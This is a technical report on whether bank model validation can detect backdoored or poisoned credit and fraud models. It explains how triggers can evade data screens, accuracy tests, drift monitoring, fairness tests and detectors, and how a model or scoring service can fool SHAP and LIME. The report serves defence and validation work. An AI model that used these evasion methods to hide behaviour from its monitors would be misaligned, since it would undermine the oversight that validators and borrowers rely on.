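Two banks could use the same pre-trained network with different example tables and reach opposite decisions on the same applicant. The network gets from the table much of what boosted trees learn in training, so a bank that validated only the network would not have validated the full system that makes its loan decisions.

The legal definitions don't settle how to classify a table of labelled examples. The US guidance describes a model as turning input data into estimates, but doesn't say whether the table belongs to the model or the input. As Alparslan notes, the EU AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and an example table isn't used that way. But the table also differs from ordinary input, because the model uses it as evidence to infer the answer. A vendor might argue that poisoned example rows are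 not "data poisoning" under Article 15 because the table isn't training data, but the article's wording on deceptive inputs would probably require safeguards anyway.

Treating the table as part of the model is more practical if the table is frozen than if it is live. If every new row in a live table created a new model, a bank that added rows every hour would have to revalidate every hour. A frozen table stays the same until somebody deliberately replaces it, so the bank can validate it together with the network and treat a replacement as an update, including by scoring recent applications with the old and new tables. A frozen table should suit most lending, since loan outcomes arrive too slowly for hourly changes to help much.

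Fraud teams have a better reason to want a live table, because they often learn within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent. The bank cannot validate every future row, but it can validate the process for adding rows, including who may enter or change a label. Alparslan recommends restricting write access, checking the table at each prediction and recording which rows the model used. The bank needs this record because an attacker can delete a poisoned row as soon as the loan is approved. If the bank has kept only the application and the score, a validator who later repeats the prediction with the cleaned table may get a different score and be unable to find out why.

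## Would the usual validation tests find a backdoor?

The usual tests would catch a crude backdoor, but they would probably miss one whose trigger uses input values within their normal ranges until somebody used it. Most of these tests average a model's behaviour over ordinary records, and very few ordinary records contain the trigger. US supervisors name many of these tests in the guidance the Federal Reserve published in April, and acknowledge that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

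### Screening the training data

A bank with development access can check the training table before it looks at the model. The simplest check compares each value with the range the lender allows, which would catch the out-of-range triggers described earlier. The limits have to come from the lender's own product rules. If the validator takes them from the training table, a planted value above the top of the scale becomes the new maximum and passes.

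Checks for duplicates and misspellings can also help. The vehicle data that Kühlem and colleagues used had no duplicates, so 200 copies of one claim would have stood out. Their health data already had about 1,100, so a few more would have been hard to notice. Deleting the extra copies might not have helped in the health data, because a single false record was enough to halve a prediction. A spelling check could have caught their most effective vehicle pattern, which depended on the misspelled brand "Mecedes".

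Outlier screening checks all the fields together. Isolation Forest splits the table at random and flags rows that end up alone after only a few splits. DBSCAN groups rows that have many close neighbours and flags the rest. Tajalli and colleagues tested both on data in which they had poisoned 2% of the records.

| Data | Method | Poisoned rows caught | Clean rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
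| Census | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest plots | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest plots | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

On the census data, both methods did worse than picking rows at random. DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones, so about one in 150 flagged rows was poisoned, compared with one in 50 in the whole table. This is probably because the researchers designed their trigger to keep poisoned rows close to the most common values, which made them look more ordinary than the clean ones.

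A clean result from an outlier screen is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned the data. Screening may still be useful, because these results come from a screen with poor settings and an attack designed to look normal. A bank would adjust a screen that flagged more than half of the clean rows, and a less careful attacker's rows might be easier to detect.

A more promising check is to compare a random sample of training rows with the original loan contracts and payment records. In the home-repair example, an attacker altered 50 of 5,000 loans. A sample of 100 rows would include at least one altered loan about 64% of the time, and a sample of 500 more than 99% of the time. The check works even if the altered values look ordinary, but it fails if a broker planted genuine loans that borrowers repaid. It also requires a vendor that is willing and able to produce the contracts.

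### Testing on loans the model has not seen

In an out-of-sample test, the validator scores records the model was not trained on and compares the scores with the known outcomes. An out-of-time test does the same with records from a later period, to check that the model still works when conditions change. The results are usually averages, such as accuracy or how well the scores separate good borrowers from bad ones.

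Suppose a bank tests a model on 100,000 loans. The table shows how much a backdoor could lower the measured accuracy if the model misclassified every record that contains the trigger.

| How often the trigger occurs naturally | Expected number in the test | Chance that the test contains none | Largest likely fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost zero | 0.1 percentage points |
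| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 14% | 0.002 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.0001 percentage points |
| Never | 0 | 100% | None |

In the last row, the backdoored model and a clean model could give identical answers on every test record, so any measure averaged over those records would be the same for both.

Testing more records helps only gradually. If a combination of input values occurs at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A bank that finds no examples in 100,000 records can be 95% confident that the combination occurs naturally in fewer than about 3 of every 100,000. At that rate, a lender with 200,000 applications a year could still receive about six. This estimate holds only if the validator knows which combination to count, and it doesn't limit how often an attacker will submit it.

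A test set taken from poisoned data can make the model look more accurate than it is. If a vendor sets aside a random fifth of the 5,000 loans, about 10 of the 1,000 test loans will be poisoned ones labelled "repaid". The backdoored model will predict "repaid" for all 10, and these predictions will be counted as correct. If it is 66% accurate on the other 990, the vendor will report 66.3%. A bank should therefore test the model on its own loans, not just review the vendor's results.

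Clean accuracy hardly changed in most of the experiments, which supports this reasoning. Tajalli and colleagues report one large exception. When they poisoned 2% of the card data with "fraud" as the target label, TabNet's clean accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.93%. Any validator would notice a fall of that size, but the figure may be a misprint, since accuracy was 99.93% with both 1% and 5% of the data poisoned.

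Ordinary variation between training runs can hide smaller changes. Kühlem and colleagues found that their neural network for health claims performed differently each time they trained it, so they reported the best of ten runs, which could have concealed a small loss of accuracy. A validator who saw a similar loss after an update would have trouble telling whether poisoning or chance had caused it.

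### Back-testing and the default rate

Unlike a test before first use, back-testing can include loans that accomplices obtained with the trigger, but those loans may be a tiny part of the portfolio.

Suppose a bank has 200,000 loans with a default rate of 3%, and accomplices add 30 defaults. The default rate rises by 30/200,000, or 0.015 percentage points. That is less than half the sampling error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance and is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200,000), or about 0.038 percentage points. The increase would reach two sampling errors, a common threshold for taking a change seriously, after about 150 extra defaults. At 10,000 per loan, the accomplices would have borrowed about 1.5 million by then. This calculation assumes a stable economy, but default rates often change by much more from one year to the next.

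Back-testing smaller groups of loans is more powerful. If 3,000 of the loans are 48-month home-repair loans, the bank would expect 90 of them to default, with a sampling error of about 9. Thirty extra defaults would be more than three times that error. The validator has to choose the right group, though. A bank that checks thousands of groups will find a few with similar excesses by chance, but it would still have only a short list to investigate.

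Another problem with fraud models is that the bank or insurer may never learn the true outcome. Kühlem and colleagues intended their vehicle model to select claims for further checks. If a trigger makes the model classify a false claim as legitimate, the insurer may never investigate it and would then record it as legitimate. A back-test would count that misclassification as a correct prediction. Card fraud is easier to check because many cardholders report payments they did not make.

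### A challenger model

A challenger model helps only if its training data don't contain the same poisoned records. A different kind of model trained on the same data isn't enough. Tajalli and colleagues designed a trigger that worked on both TabNet and XGBoost, so if a bank compared the two, they would agree on records with the trigger.

A bank could train the challenger on its own past loans instead. In the network-traffic experiments described earlier, the trigger fooled two tabular foundation models but never an XGBoost model trained only on clean rows. For a loan with the home-repair trigger, the vendor's model might predict a default probability of 2% and the bank's challenger 20%.

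Banks often compare the two models' overall accuracy, which would hide this difference for the same reason as before. The validator needs to list the individual applications on which the models disagree most. Many entries will be harmless, because two models that are each right about two thirds of the time can disagree often. The list would be more useful if the validator sorted it by the size of the disagreement and looked for repeated combinations of values.

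The list won't reveal the backdoor if no application has the trigger, so this test works best as a continuing check on live applications. It also suits large banks better. A small lender with a few thousand loans, of which perhaps 100 defaulted, may be able to train only a weak challenger model, which is probably why it bought the vendor's model.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis is one of the few standard tests that can activate a trigger nobody has used, and a bank can run it with score-only access.

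Changing one field at a time can expose a trigger that uses three fields, because some applicants already have two of the values. Applicant C in the earlier table wanted 6,000 over 48 months for home repairs, and the model predicted default. If the validator varied only C's amount, the prediction would change to "will repay" at exactly 10,000.

Suppose 8% of applicants ask for 10,000, 6% want home repairs and 25% choose 48 months, and that these choices are unrelated. About 36 of every 1,000 applicants would have exactly two of the three values, and changing their remaining field to the third value would activate the backdoor.

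The validator would have to look at individual applicants, though. Many sensitivity reports show the average score for all applicants as one field changes. With the amount set to 10,000, about 15 of 1,000 applicants would have the full trigger. If each one's default probability fell from 20% to 2%, the average would fall by only 0.27 percentage points. Boosted trees produce jagged curves, so a dip of that size would be easy to ignore. The individual curves would show the predicted risk of those 15 applicants dropping sharply at 10,000 but not at slightly higher or lower amounts, a pattern that rarely has a good business reason.

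A test that changed the loan amount in steps of 500 would find the trigger at 10,000 but miss the edited rule for exactly 10,370.

The 2011 US guidance also recommended changing several inputs at once. If the validator changes two fields together, an application needs to start with only one of the three trigger values, and about 35% would. But with 30 fields and 50 values for each, the validator would have to calculate about 1.1 million scores per application, compared with 1,500 when changing one field at a time. A bank that holds the model file can do this on its own computers for a sample of applications, but a bank with score-only access would need the vendor's permission and might have to pay for each score.

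A systematic test of this kind could therefore find a trigger made of two or three specific values, but it is unlikely to find one like CatBack's, which shifts many fields by set amounts. Trying a few random combinations probably wouldn't find either kind.

Stress tests usually change many records in the same direction, for example by cutting every income by 20% to simulate a recession. They measure how well the model performs in bad conditions and would activate a trigger only by accident. A backdoor can also keep working when the model's ordinary accuracy drops. When Tajalli and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the fields in each test record with new values, SAINT's clean accuracy on the census data fell from about 86% to 70%, but the attack success rate was still 96%. A validator running this test would correctly report that the model handled unusual data badly, but would learn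 nothing about the trigger.

### Explanations of individual scores

SHAP is a popular method for explaining a model's output. It divides the difference between one applicant's score and an average score among the fields. In principle, it adds the fields in every possible order and averages each field's effect on the score.

Suppose a backdoor subtracts 2.5 from the risk score when a loan's amount, purpose and term all match its trigger. SHAP averages each field's effect over all the orders in which the fields can be added. The score drops by 2.5 only when the last of the three is added, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of about −0.83. A validator who looked at the explanation for a triggered loan would see that "home repair" had reduced this applicant's risk far more than it did for others borrowing for home repairs. That is a good clue, but the validator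 would need to have a triggered loan to see it.

Validators also average these explanations to rank the fields by importance. Two triggered loans in 100,000 would add less than 0.00002 to the average importance of each field, so the ranking wouldn't change. Pleiter and colleagues, who used the models' built-in importance scores, report that rankings remained mostly unchanged after poisoning, but they give few details. In their example, the trigger field was already the most important one before the attack, so it couldn't rise. A trigger in a normally unimportant field might change the ranking more, particularly if the validator calculated it on the poisoned training data.

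A model can also be built to mislead the explanation method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this with SHAP and LIME, another popular method. Both create artificial versions of a record and track how the model's answers change. Many of these artificial records look unlike real ones, so the researchers built models that applied a biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to records that looked artificial.

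One of their tests used data on 1,000 German loan applicants and a biased rule that used only gender. After the researchers disguised the model, LIME ranked a harmless field, the loan rate as a percentage of income, as the most important one for 91% of the test applicants. The attack was less effective against SHAP but still moved the importance away from gender for 85% of them. The disguise also made the model follow the biased rule less consistently, and the version designed to mislead SHAP gave the same answer as the rule for only 80% of real applicants.

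These models discriminated against ordinary applicants all the time, so they were not backdoored in this report's sense. The technique still matters for a bank with score-only access, because an attacker who controls the vendor's scoring service could try to recognise a validator's artificial records and score them with a clean model. Sensitivity tests would be vulnerable too, but real past applications with one plausible change should be harder to recognise than random combinations of values.

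Later researchers have proposed defences. *SHLIME* (2025) combines SHAP and LIME, which has some logic because Slack and colleagues found that models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, though those disguised against SHAP sometimes fooled LIME. The method in *Rule of Thumb*, by Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), uses real records instead of artificial ones and finds which field values best predict the model's answers to them. The researchers describe it as invulnerable to the adversarial attacks that mislead other explanation methods. It also needs no extra queries, whereas SHAP typically needs 500 per explanation and LIME 5,000.

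But avoiding artificial records makes an unused trigger even harder to find, because if no real application contains the trigger's combination of values, the model's outputs for real applications carry no information about it. Rawal and colleagues' method also adds up a separate effect for each field, so it cannot directly represent a rule that applies only when three values occur together.

A vendor can also change an explanation without touching the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into ranges before running SHAP. For one person the model rejected, age fell from the most important field to the fifth. In some other cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. They also describe earlier attacks that altered the data SHAP uses for comparison. A chart of important fields in a vendor's documentation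 is therefore weak evidence about the model, and a validator should calculate its own explanations from the original field values.

### Fairness tests

A fairness test compares approval rates or errors between groups. It would find a backdoor that affected many ordinary applicants in one group, but not one that approved a few dozen accomplices.

Simple fairness tests can detect discrimination that explanation tools miss. The disguised models that Slack and colleagues built still discriminated against real people. A table of outcomes for men and women in the German data would have shown a large gap, even when SHAP and LIME attributed the model's decisions to a harmless field.

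Someone who controls the scores can interfere with this test as well. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes attacks that make small, random-looking changes to a model's outputs after training. The changes moved the results of AIF360, an open-source set of fairness measures, towards values the attacker chose, and affected SHAP's estimates of how much protected characteristics mattered. A bank should therefore run fairness tests on the scores it used for real decisions, not on a separate set the vendor produced for the test.

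### Drift monitoring

Drift monitoring checks whether applications or scores have changed since the bank approved the model. A common measure is the population stability index. The bank divides a field's values into groups and sums (a − e) × ln(a/e) across them, where e is a group's original share and a is its current share. Many banks start investigating when the index exceeds 0.1.

Suppose 6% of a lender's 200,000 applications in a year are for home repairs, and accomplices add 40 more. The share rises from 6.00% to 6.02%, and the population stability index is less than one millionth. If a fraud ring instead submits 500 such applications in a week when the lender normally gets 4,000, the share rises to 16% and the index to about 0.12. Drift monitoring can therefore catch an attacker who submits many applications at once, provided the bank runs it weekly and on the right field. In an annual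 report, even the 500 applications would barely change the index.

Retraining a model in response to drift may do more against a backdoor than monitoring for drift does. Tajalli and colleagues changed the values in a quarter of the columns, in all the test records and a quarter of the training records, and retrained the models. The attack success rate for TabNet fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data, but for SAINT it stayed at 99% and 92%. They suggest that scheduled retraining might remove backdoors over time, but these results are too uneven for a bank to rely on it. Retraining also gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned records.

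### Reviewing surprising cases

Reviewers who look at individual loans can notice patterns that averages hide. Suppose the bank lists every defaulted loan that the model had given a default probability of 2% or less. The list might contain 600 ordinary loans and the 30 triggered ones. If the validator keeps only the borrowers who never made a payment, all 30 triggered loans and perhaps 20 ordinary ones remain. The 30 triggered loans would have the same amount, purpose and term, which an attentive reviewer should notice within an hour.

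This list could expose a backdoor only after the bank had lost the money. The accomplices could also stay off it by making a few payments before they stopped. A trigger that shifted values without producing a repeated combination would be harder to see.

Reviewing surprising approvals can catch a backdoor earlier. Applicant B earned 18,000, and the model predicted a default until the application contained the trigger. A loan officer who saw such a low income beside an almost perfect score would have reason to question it. US supervisors note in guidance published by the Federal Reserve that business managers may challenge a model's methods or assumptions when its outcomes are unexpected. If the bank approves loans automatically, it has to select some for a person to read, starting with those where the score and a simple measure such as income disagree most.

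For fraud models, the equivalent is to investigate a random sample of the cases the model classified as legitimate. If an insurer checks 5% of them, and 30 contain the trigger, the sample will include at least one about 79% of the time. The investigator may not recognise it as a sign of a backdoor, because the model also misses some fraud through ordinary error. To check, the investigator can resubmit the missed claim with one field changed each time. If the model flags the claim when an apparently irrelevant detail changes, such as the day of the week, the insurer should look at other claims that share the original value.

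## Which tests are designed to find backdoors, and do they work on tabular models?

Researchers designed most backdoor tests for neural networks that classify images or text. A few have worked on tabular neural networks, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they work on boosted trees. One well-known test cannot flag a backdoor in a model with only two possible outputs, such as "will repay" and "will default". Most of the tests also need more access to the model than a bank has if it sees only scores.

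### Finding poisoned records with development access

A bank that holds the training data can run Spectral Signatures. Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns each record into a list of internal numbers, its activations. A network that has learned a trigger must represent it somewhere in those numbers, so poisoned records may stand apart there even if their fields look ordinary. The test has four steps:

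1. Run every training record through the network and save the activations from one of its last layers. Pleiter and colleagues used 64 activations from TabNet.
2. Take the records with one label and find the direction in which their activations vary most. In mathematical terms, this is the top singular vector, v.
3. Give each record x the score ((h(x) − h̄) · v)², where h(x) is its list of activations and h̄ is the average list.
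4. Inspect or remove the records with the highest scores, then retrain the model.

The test works only if the poisoned records cause much of the variation. Suppose they lie 6 units from the other "repaid" loans in one direction. Ordinary loans have a variance of 0.25 in that direction and up to 0.5 in others. If 2% of the "repaid" loans are poisoned, they add 0.02 × 0.98 × 6², or about 0.7, to the variance in that direction. It then has the greatest variance of any direction, so the poisoned loans get high scores. If only 0.2% are poisoned, they add about 0.07. Another direction then has more variance, and the test probably misses them.

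Pleiter and colleagues found that the scores clearly separated poisoned from clean records in most of their tests on TabNet. The separation was weaker for the in-range trigger on the forest data, and the two groups overlapped on the particle data, where the trigger values already led a clean model to the target label. Spectral Signatures did much worse against the CatBack attack in tests by Tajalli and colleagues. It mostly exposed the attack on the bank-marketing data but failed in more than 75% of all cases. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the earlier triggers were more obvious. An attacker who knows that a bank will run this test can often defeat it.

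In the CatBack study, Tajalli and colleagues also gave the test the true poisoning rate, which a bank would not know. The test then removed 1.5 times that share of the records. From the 5,000 loans with 50 altered records, it would remove 75, at least 25 of them unaltered. A bank that guessed a rate of 0.2% instead of 1% would remove 15 and leave at least 35 altered records in the data.

Boosted trees have no activations, so a bank can't run Spectral Signatures on them directly. It could instead train a small neural network on the vendor's data and run the method on that, because the aim is to find poisoned records, which are the same whichever model is trained on them. This seems reasonable, since CatBack's poisoned data affected both boosted trees and neural networks, but neither study tried it.

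A bank that pays a firm to train a model on the bank's own loans could also compare that model with models it trains itself. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes this test for an authority that provides the training data and knows the training recipe. The authority builds a pool of its own models and measures how far the suspect model is from them. Boosted trees train quickly enough for a bank to do the same. If the bank's models disagreed with each other on 2 to 4% of applications and the firm's model disagreed with them on 9%, the bank would have reason to ask the firm for an explanation. As with a challenger model, the comparison is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if none of the test applications contains the trigger.

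### Reconstructing a trigger from the model file

Neural Cleanse is a well-known test for a defender who has the model but not its training data. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any input. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's target label, so the change needed to produce that label should be unusually small.

To decide what counts as unusual, the test compares the sizes of these changes across labels. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

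anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The test flags an index above 2. Suppose a model has seven labels and the sizes are 2, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12. The median is 10 and the MAD is 1, so the label with size 2 has an index of 8/1.4826, or about 5.4. The other labels all have indexes below 1.4.

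Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model X-ray* that Neural Cleanse needs the model's parameters and gradients. Gradients show how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. A boosted-tree score stays flat and then jumps when a field crosses a threshold, so it has no useful gradients for Neural Cleanse to follow.

Beatrix also needs access to a neural network's internal activations. It measures how strongly different activations occur together and learns the normal range from a small set of clean records. It can flag individual inputs outside this range. It can also score each label and look for an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which introduced the method, tested it on image datasets with 10 to 100 classes and reported good results with only 30 clean images per class.

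### Why two classes are not enough

Most credit and fraud models have two classes, and the anomaly index then always has the same value. Let the two sizes be a and b. Their median is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it:

- median = (a + b)/2
- MAD = |a − b|/2
- anomaly index = (|a − b|/2) / (1.4826 × |a − b|/2) = 1/1.4826 = 0.6745

The sizes cancel out of the formula, so both labels score 0.6745 whenever the two sizes differ. Sizes of 2 and 10 give this score, and so do sizes of 0.01 and 10, even though a change as small as 0.01 would be a very strong sign of a shortcut. The index can therefore never reach 2, and if the sizes are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

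Tajalli and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their results fit it. They report Neural Cleanse scores for 12 backdoored and 12 clean two-class models. Of these 24 scores, 18 round to 0.67 and 23 are between 0.66 and 0.69. They treat the low scores as a complete failure of the test and as evidence that CatBack is stealthy, but a two-class model should score 0.6745 whether or not it has a backdoor. A small constant added to the program to avoid division by zero could explain the scores slightly below this value, but not the four slightly above it.

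Beatrix has the same problem when it compares labels. Its index has the same form and constant, and its alarm level is e², or about 7.4. Tajalli and colleagues report the natural logarithm of the index, so the alarm level becomes 2. The logarithm of 0.6745 is −0.3938, and 11 of their 12 two-class results equal this number to within 0.0001. The twelfth is −9.2103, the logarithm of 0.0001, which looks like a minimum value set in the program. These results don't measure whether Beatrix could flag individual records that contain the trigger.

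Only the forest dataset, which has seven classes, was a fair test of the Neural Cleanse and Beatrix indexes. Neural Cleanse failed on it, scoring a backdoored TabNet at 0.005 and a clean one at 1.91. None of the three backdoored models reached its alarm level of 2. The Beatrix scores were also far below that test's alarm level. These results are evidence against both tests, but they come from three neural networks on one dataset.

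Pleiter and colleagues had already warned that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes. They cite a 2022 method by Xiang and colleagues, designed for two-class models, as an effective alternative, but they did not test it. A bank could also compare the two trigger sizes with those from clean models that it trained itself. It should disregard a vendor's report that a two-class credit model passed Neural Cleanse with a score of 0.67.

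### Detectors trained on known good and bad models

Another approach is to train many models, put backdoors in half of them, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The largest programme of this kind was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its teams competed to identify the backdoored models in hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

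No round of the competition used loan data or boosted trees. The closest round used small neural networks that classified PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 numerical fields, such as the page count. The triggers set between 3 and 30 important fields to their most or least common values, and the attackers left the labels unchanged. Another round used yes-or-no fields describing Android apps.

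The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Models | What the detector used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PDF files | Summary of the weights | 0.67 |
| PDF files | All the weights | 0.80 |
| PDF files | Gradients on inputs meant to contain triggers | 0.91 |
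| Android apps, all attacks | Gradients | 0.87 |
| Android apps, hardest attack | Gradients | 0.62 |

The best PDF result relied on inputs meant to contain triggers, which a bank would not normally have. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.91 would raise many false alarms. It might catch 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 vendor models had a backdoor, it would flag 8 of those and about 149 clean models, so only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. The true share of backdoored models is unknown and may be much lower than 1%.

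Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, detected backdoors by fitting a logistic regression to the 1,000 network weights that best separated clean from backdoored models. The detector's AUC was 0.89 or higher in five of six TrojAI rounds. In the sixth, on object detection, it was 0.52, barely better than chance.

The method worked best when all the models started from the same pre-trained network, because the researchers could subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare, since two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. For one set of these networks, which read handwritten digits, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 when the researchers sorted the weights in each layer by size, which removes the effect of neuron order.

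A bank would struggle to assemble the examples for such a detector. Huster and colleagues concentrated on rounds with at least 40 known models of each design, whereas a bank usually has one model from a vendor and no certified clean copies. The bank could train its own examples, but the vendor's model might look suspicious just because the vendor used different data or settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the first version of its detector made this kind of mistake, flagging two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

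This comparison could be useful when a vendor adapts a public tabular foundation model, because the bank can download the original and examine what changed. No one seems to have published a test of it on tabular models.

### Reading the branches of boosted trees

Very few published results cover backdoor detection in tree models. The CatBack tables for Neural Cleanse and Beatrix omit XGBoost, and Pleiter and colleagues tested their defences only on neural networks. The random-forest search by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, is an exception, but it needed 50 records that already contained the trigger. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) covers XGBoost and similar programs, but its detector is designed to find evasion attacks rather than backdoors.

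There also seem to be no backdoor detectors from 2026 made for boosted trees or other tabular models. Recent work on other kinds of model gives a reason to be careful about borrowing their tests. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports about 96% average accuracy for its own detector in its two main settings. On the same attacks, ODSCAN, a detector that did well in TrojAI, was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Since a detector can fail on a new attack even against the kind of model it was built for, success on image models is weak evidence that a test will work on models trained on loan data.

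Trees do have one advantage, which is that a validator with the model file can read every rule. Since a boosted model adds up its trees, three fields can have a joint effect beyond their separate and pairwise effects only if all three appear on the same path through some tree. The validator can therefore test the paths that exist instead of every possible combination of values:

1. List every path from the top of a tree to a final value, with its conditions. A path might require an amount between 9,950 and 10,050, the purpose "home repair" and a term between 42 and 54 months.
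2. Take 200 applications that the model declines, and change each one just enough to meet the conditions.
3. Score them again with the whole model, and list the paths that turn most refusals into approvals.

A model with 500 trees and 16 final values per tree has 8,000 paths. Testing each path on 200 applications requires 1.6 million scores, which takes less than three minutes at 10,000 scores a second. Training usually spreads a strong effect over many trees, but those trees should have similar conditions, so an application that meets one path's conditions will often meet the others'. Trying several values within each range makes this more likely, because the ranges may overlap only partly.

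The thresholds can also point to the kind of empty final group described earlier. If loan amounts are whole numbers, a rule that matches only 10,370 needs one threshold just below that amount and one just above it. A narrow range around 10,000 is less suspicious because many people borrow that amount.

No published study seems to have measured how well this path test works. It would not reliably detect a backdoor made of many small effects in different trees, none of which changes a decision by itself. A bank can roughly estimate how well the test works by trying it on a test copy of the model with a planted rule, as suggested earlier.

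### Searching with scores alone

A bank with score-only access can still train a detector on its own clean and backdoored models, using their outputs on a fixed set of inputs instead of their weights. Su and colleagues describe one such method, MNTD, and caution that its success depends on how closely the attacks used in training resemble the real one.

Model X-ray needs only predicted labels from the model. It takes three clean images, creates thousands of mixtures and extensions of them, and maps the label the model gives to each. In a backdoored model, the target label tends to cover much of the map. The method worked well on images but is hard to apply to loans. Loan purposes such as "car" and "home repair" can't be sensibly mixed, and a large area of "will repay" may only mean that most borrowers repay.

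Direct search suits tabular models better. The validator takes applications that the model declines, sets one or more fields to chosen values, and counts how many the model now approves. Suppose there are 30 fields with 20 values to try in each, the validator tests each combination on 200 applications, and the model scores 10,000 applications a second. For a trigger that uses k fields, the number of combinations is the number of ways to choose k fields from 30, multiplied by 20ᵏ.

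| Fields in the trigger | Combinations | Scores needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 120,000 | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 174,000 | 34.8 million | 58 minutes |
| 3 | 32.5 million | 6.5 billion | 7.5 days |
| 4 | 4.4 billion | 877 billion | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 456 billion | 91 trillion | 289 years |

A bank with the model file could spread the three-field search over ten computers and finish in less than a day. If the bank can only get scores from the model, price may matter more than time. At a tenth of a cent per score, the two-field search would cost about $35,000 and the three-field search about $6.5 million.

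Starting with the fields that applicants choose themselves also saves a lot of time. With eight such fields, the three-field search takes about two and a half hours and the four-field search takes 2.6 days.

For triggers made of common values, the one-field sensitivity test described earlier needs less computation than the exhaustive search. Running it on 20,000 applicants takes 12 million scores, or 20 minutes, and about 720 of those applicants would be one change away from the full home-repair trigger. The exhaustive search is mainly useful for triggers made of rare values.

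### When an ordinary field looks like a trigger

This search is easier to run than to interpret. In an appendix, Pleiter and colleagues set one field at a time to each possible value, including some slightly outside its range, and watched how the predictions changed. In the forest data, the trigger was a high elevation. The backdoored model consistently predicted the target label at high elevations, but a clean model predicted a different label there just as consistently. At elevations near 500, the backdoored model put every record in a class that was not the target.

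When the trigger was in a less important field, the slope of the land, the search's false leads disappeared and the real trigger stood out. On the LendingClub loans, a single sub-grade value was enough to make a clean model put more than 90% of records in one class. A search for the smallest effective change would probably report that value before it found a real two-field trigger. Pleiter and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence is hard to adapt to tabular data.

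A lender's own risk grade should strongly affect the model's output. Reese and colleagues found similar weaknesses in clean image models, which they call "natural Trojans". One TrojAI team reduced the resulting false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger just reproduced the ordinary differences between two classes. This check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse on images by 25%.

A bank could make a similar correction by running the same search on a challenger model trained on its own loans. If both models respond strongly to a better sub-grade, the effect probably reflects real credit risk. If only the vendor's model responds to a particular combination of amount, purpose and term, that combination is a stronger candidate for a backdoor trigger.

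The validator can also check whether the fields have a much larger effect together than separately. The bank can calculate the total score before the logistic function from the vendor's output as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the default probability. Suppose changing the amount alone lowers an applicant's total by 0.1, the purpose alone by 0.1, and the term alone by 0.4. If the effects added up, changing all three would lower the total by 0.6. If the total falls by 3.1 instead, the extra 2.5 needs a business reason.

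Neither correction will remove every false lead. If only one in 100,000 harmless three-field combinations passed the filter, the validator would still have about 325 to review. The extra-effect check would also discard a trigger that used only one field.

Even a complete search covers only triggers that set fields to the values on the list. It would usually miss these:

- A fixed change to field values, such as CatBack's, because there is no single value to find.
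- An exact value between two tested ones, such as 10,370.
- A relationship between fields, such as a loan equal to exactly 37% of annual income. The search could find it only if the model also had a field for that ratio and the validator changed that field directly.
- A blank field, unless the validator includes "missing" among the 20 values.

A validator can easily close the last gap with any level of access. For boosted trees, a validator who has the model file can also close the second gap by reading the thresholds to see exactly which amounts to try.

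## Can anyone prove that a model has no backdoor?

Nobody can prove this for every kind of model. Cryptographers have shown that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible set of queries will reveal. In a few kinds of neural network, the backdoor can also be hidden from a tester who reads every weight. A bank that holds the model file can prove narrower statements, such as that two particular fields can't move a score by more than a given amount.

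### Undetectability as a game

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves them. Their definition of an undetectable backdoor amounts to a game:

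1. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, an honest trainer produces the model by an agreed method. On tails, a dishonest trainer produces one with a backdoor and keeps the secret key that activates it.
2. The tester examines the model, either through its scores alone or with the complete file.
3. The tester guesses which trainer made it.

The backdoor is undetectable if no tester with limited computing power does noticeably better than chance:

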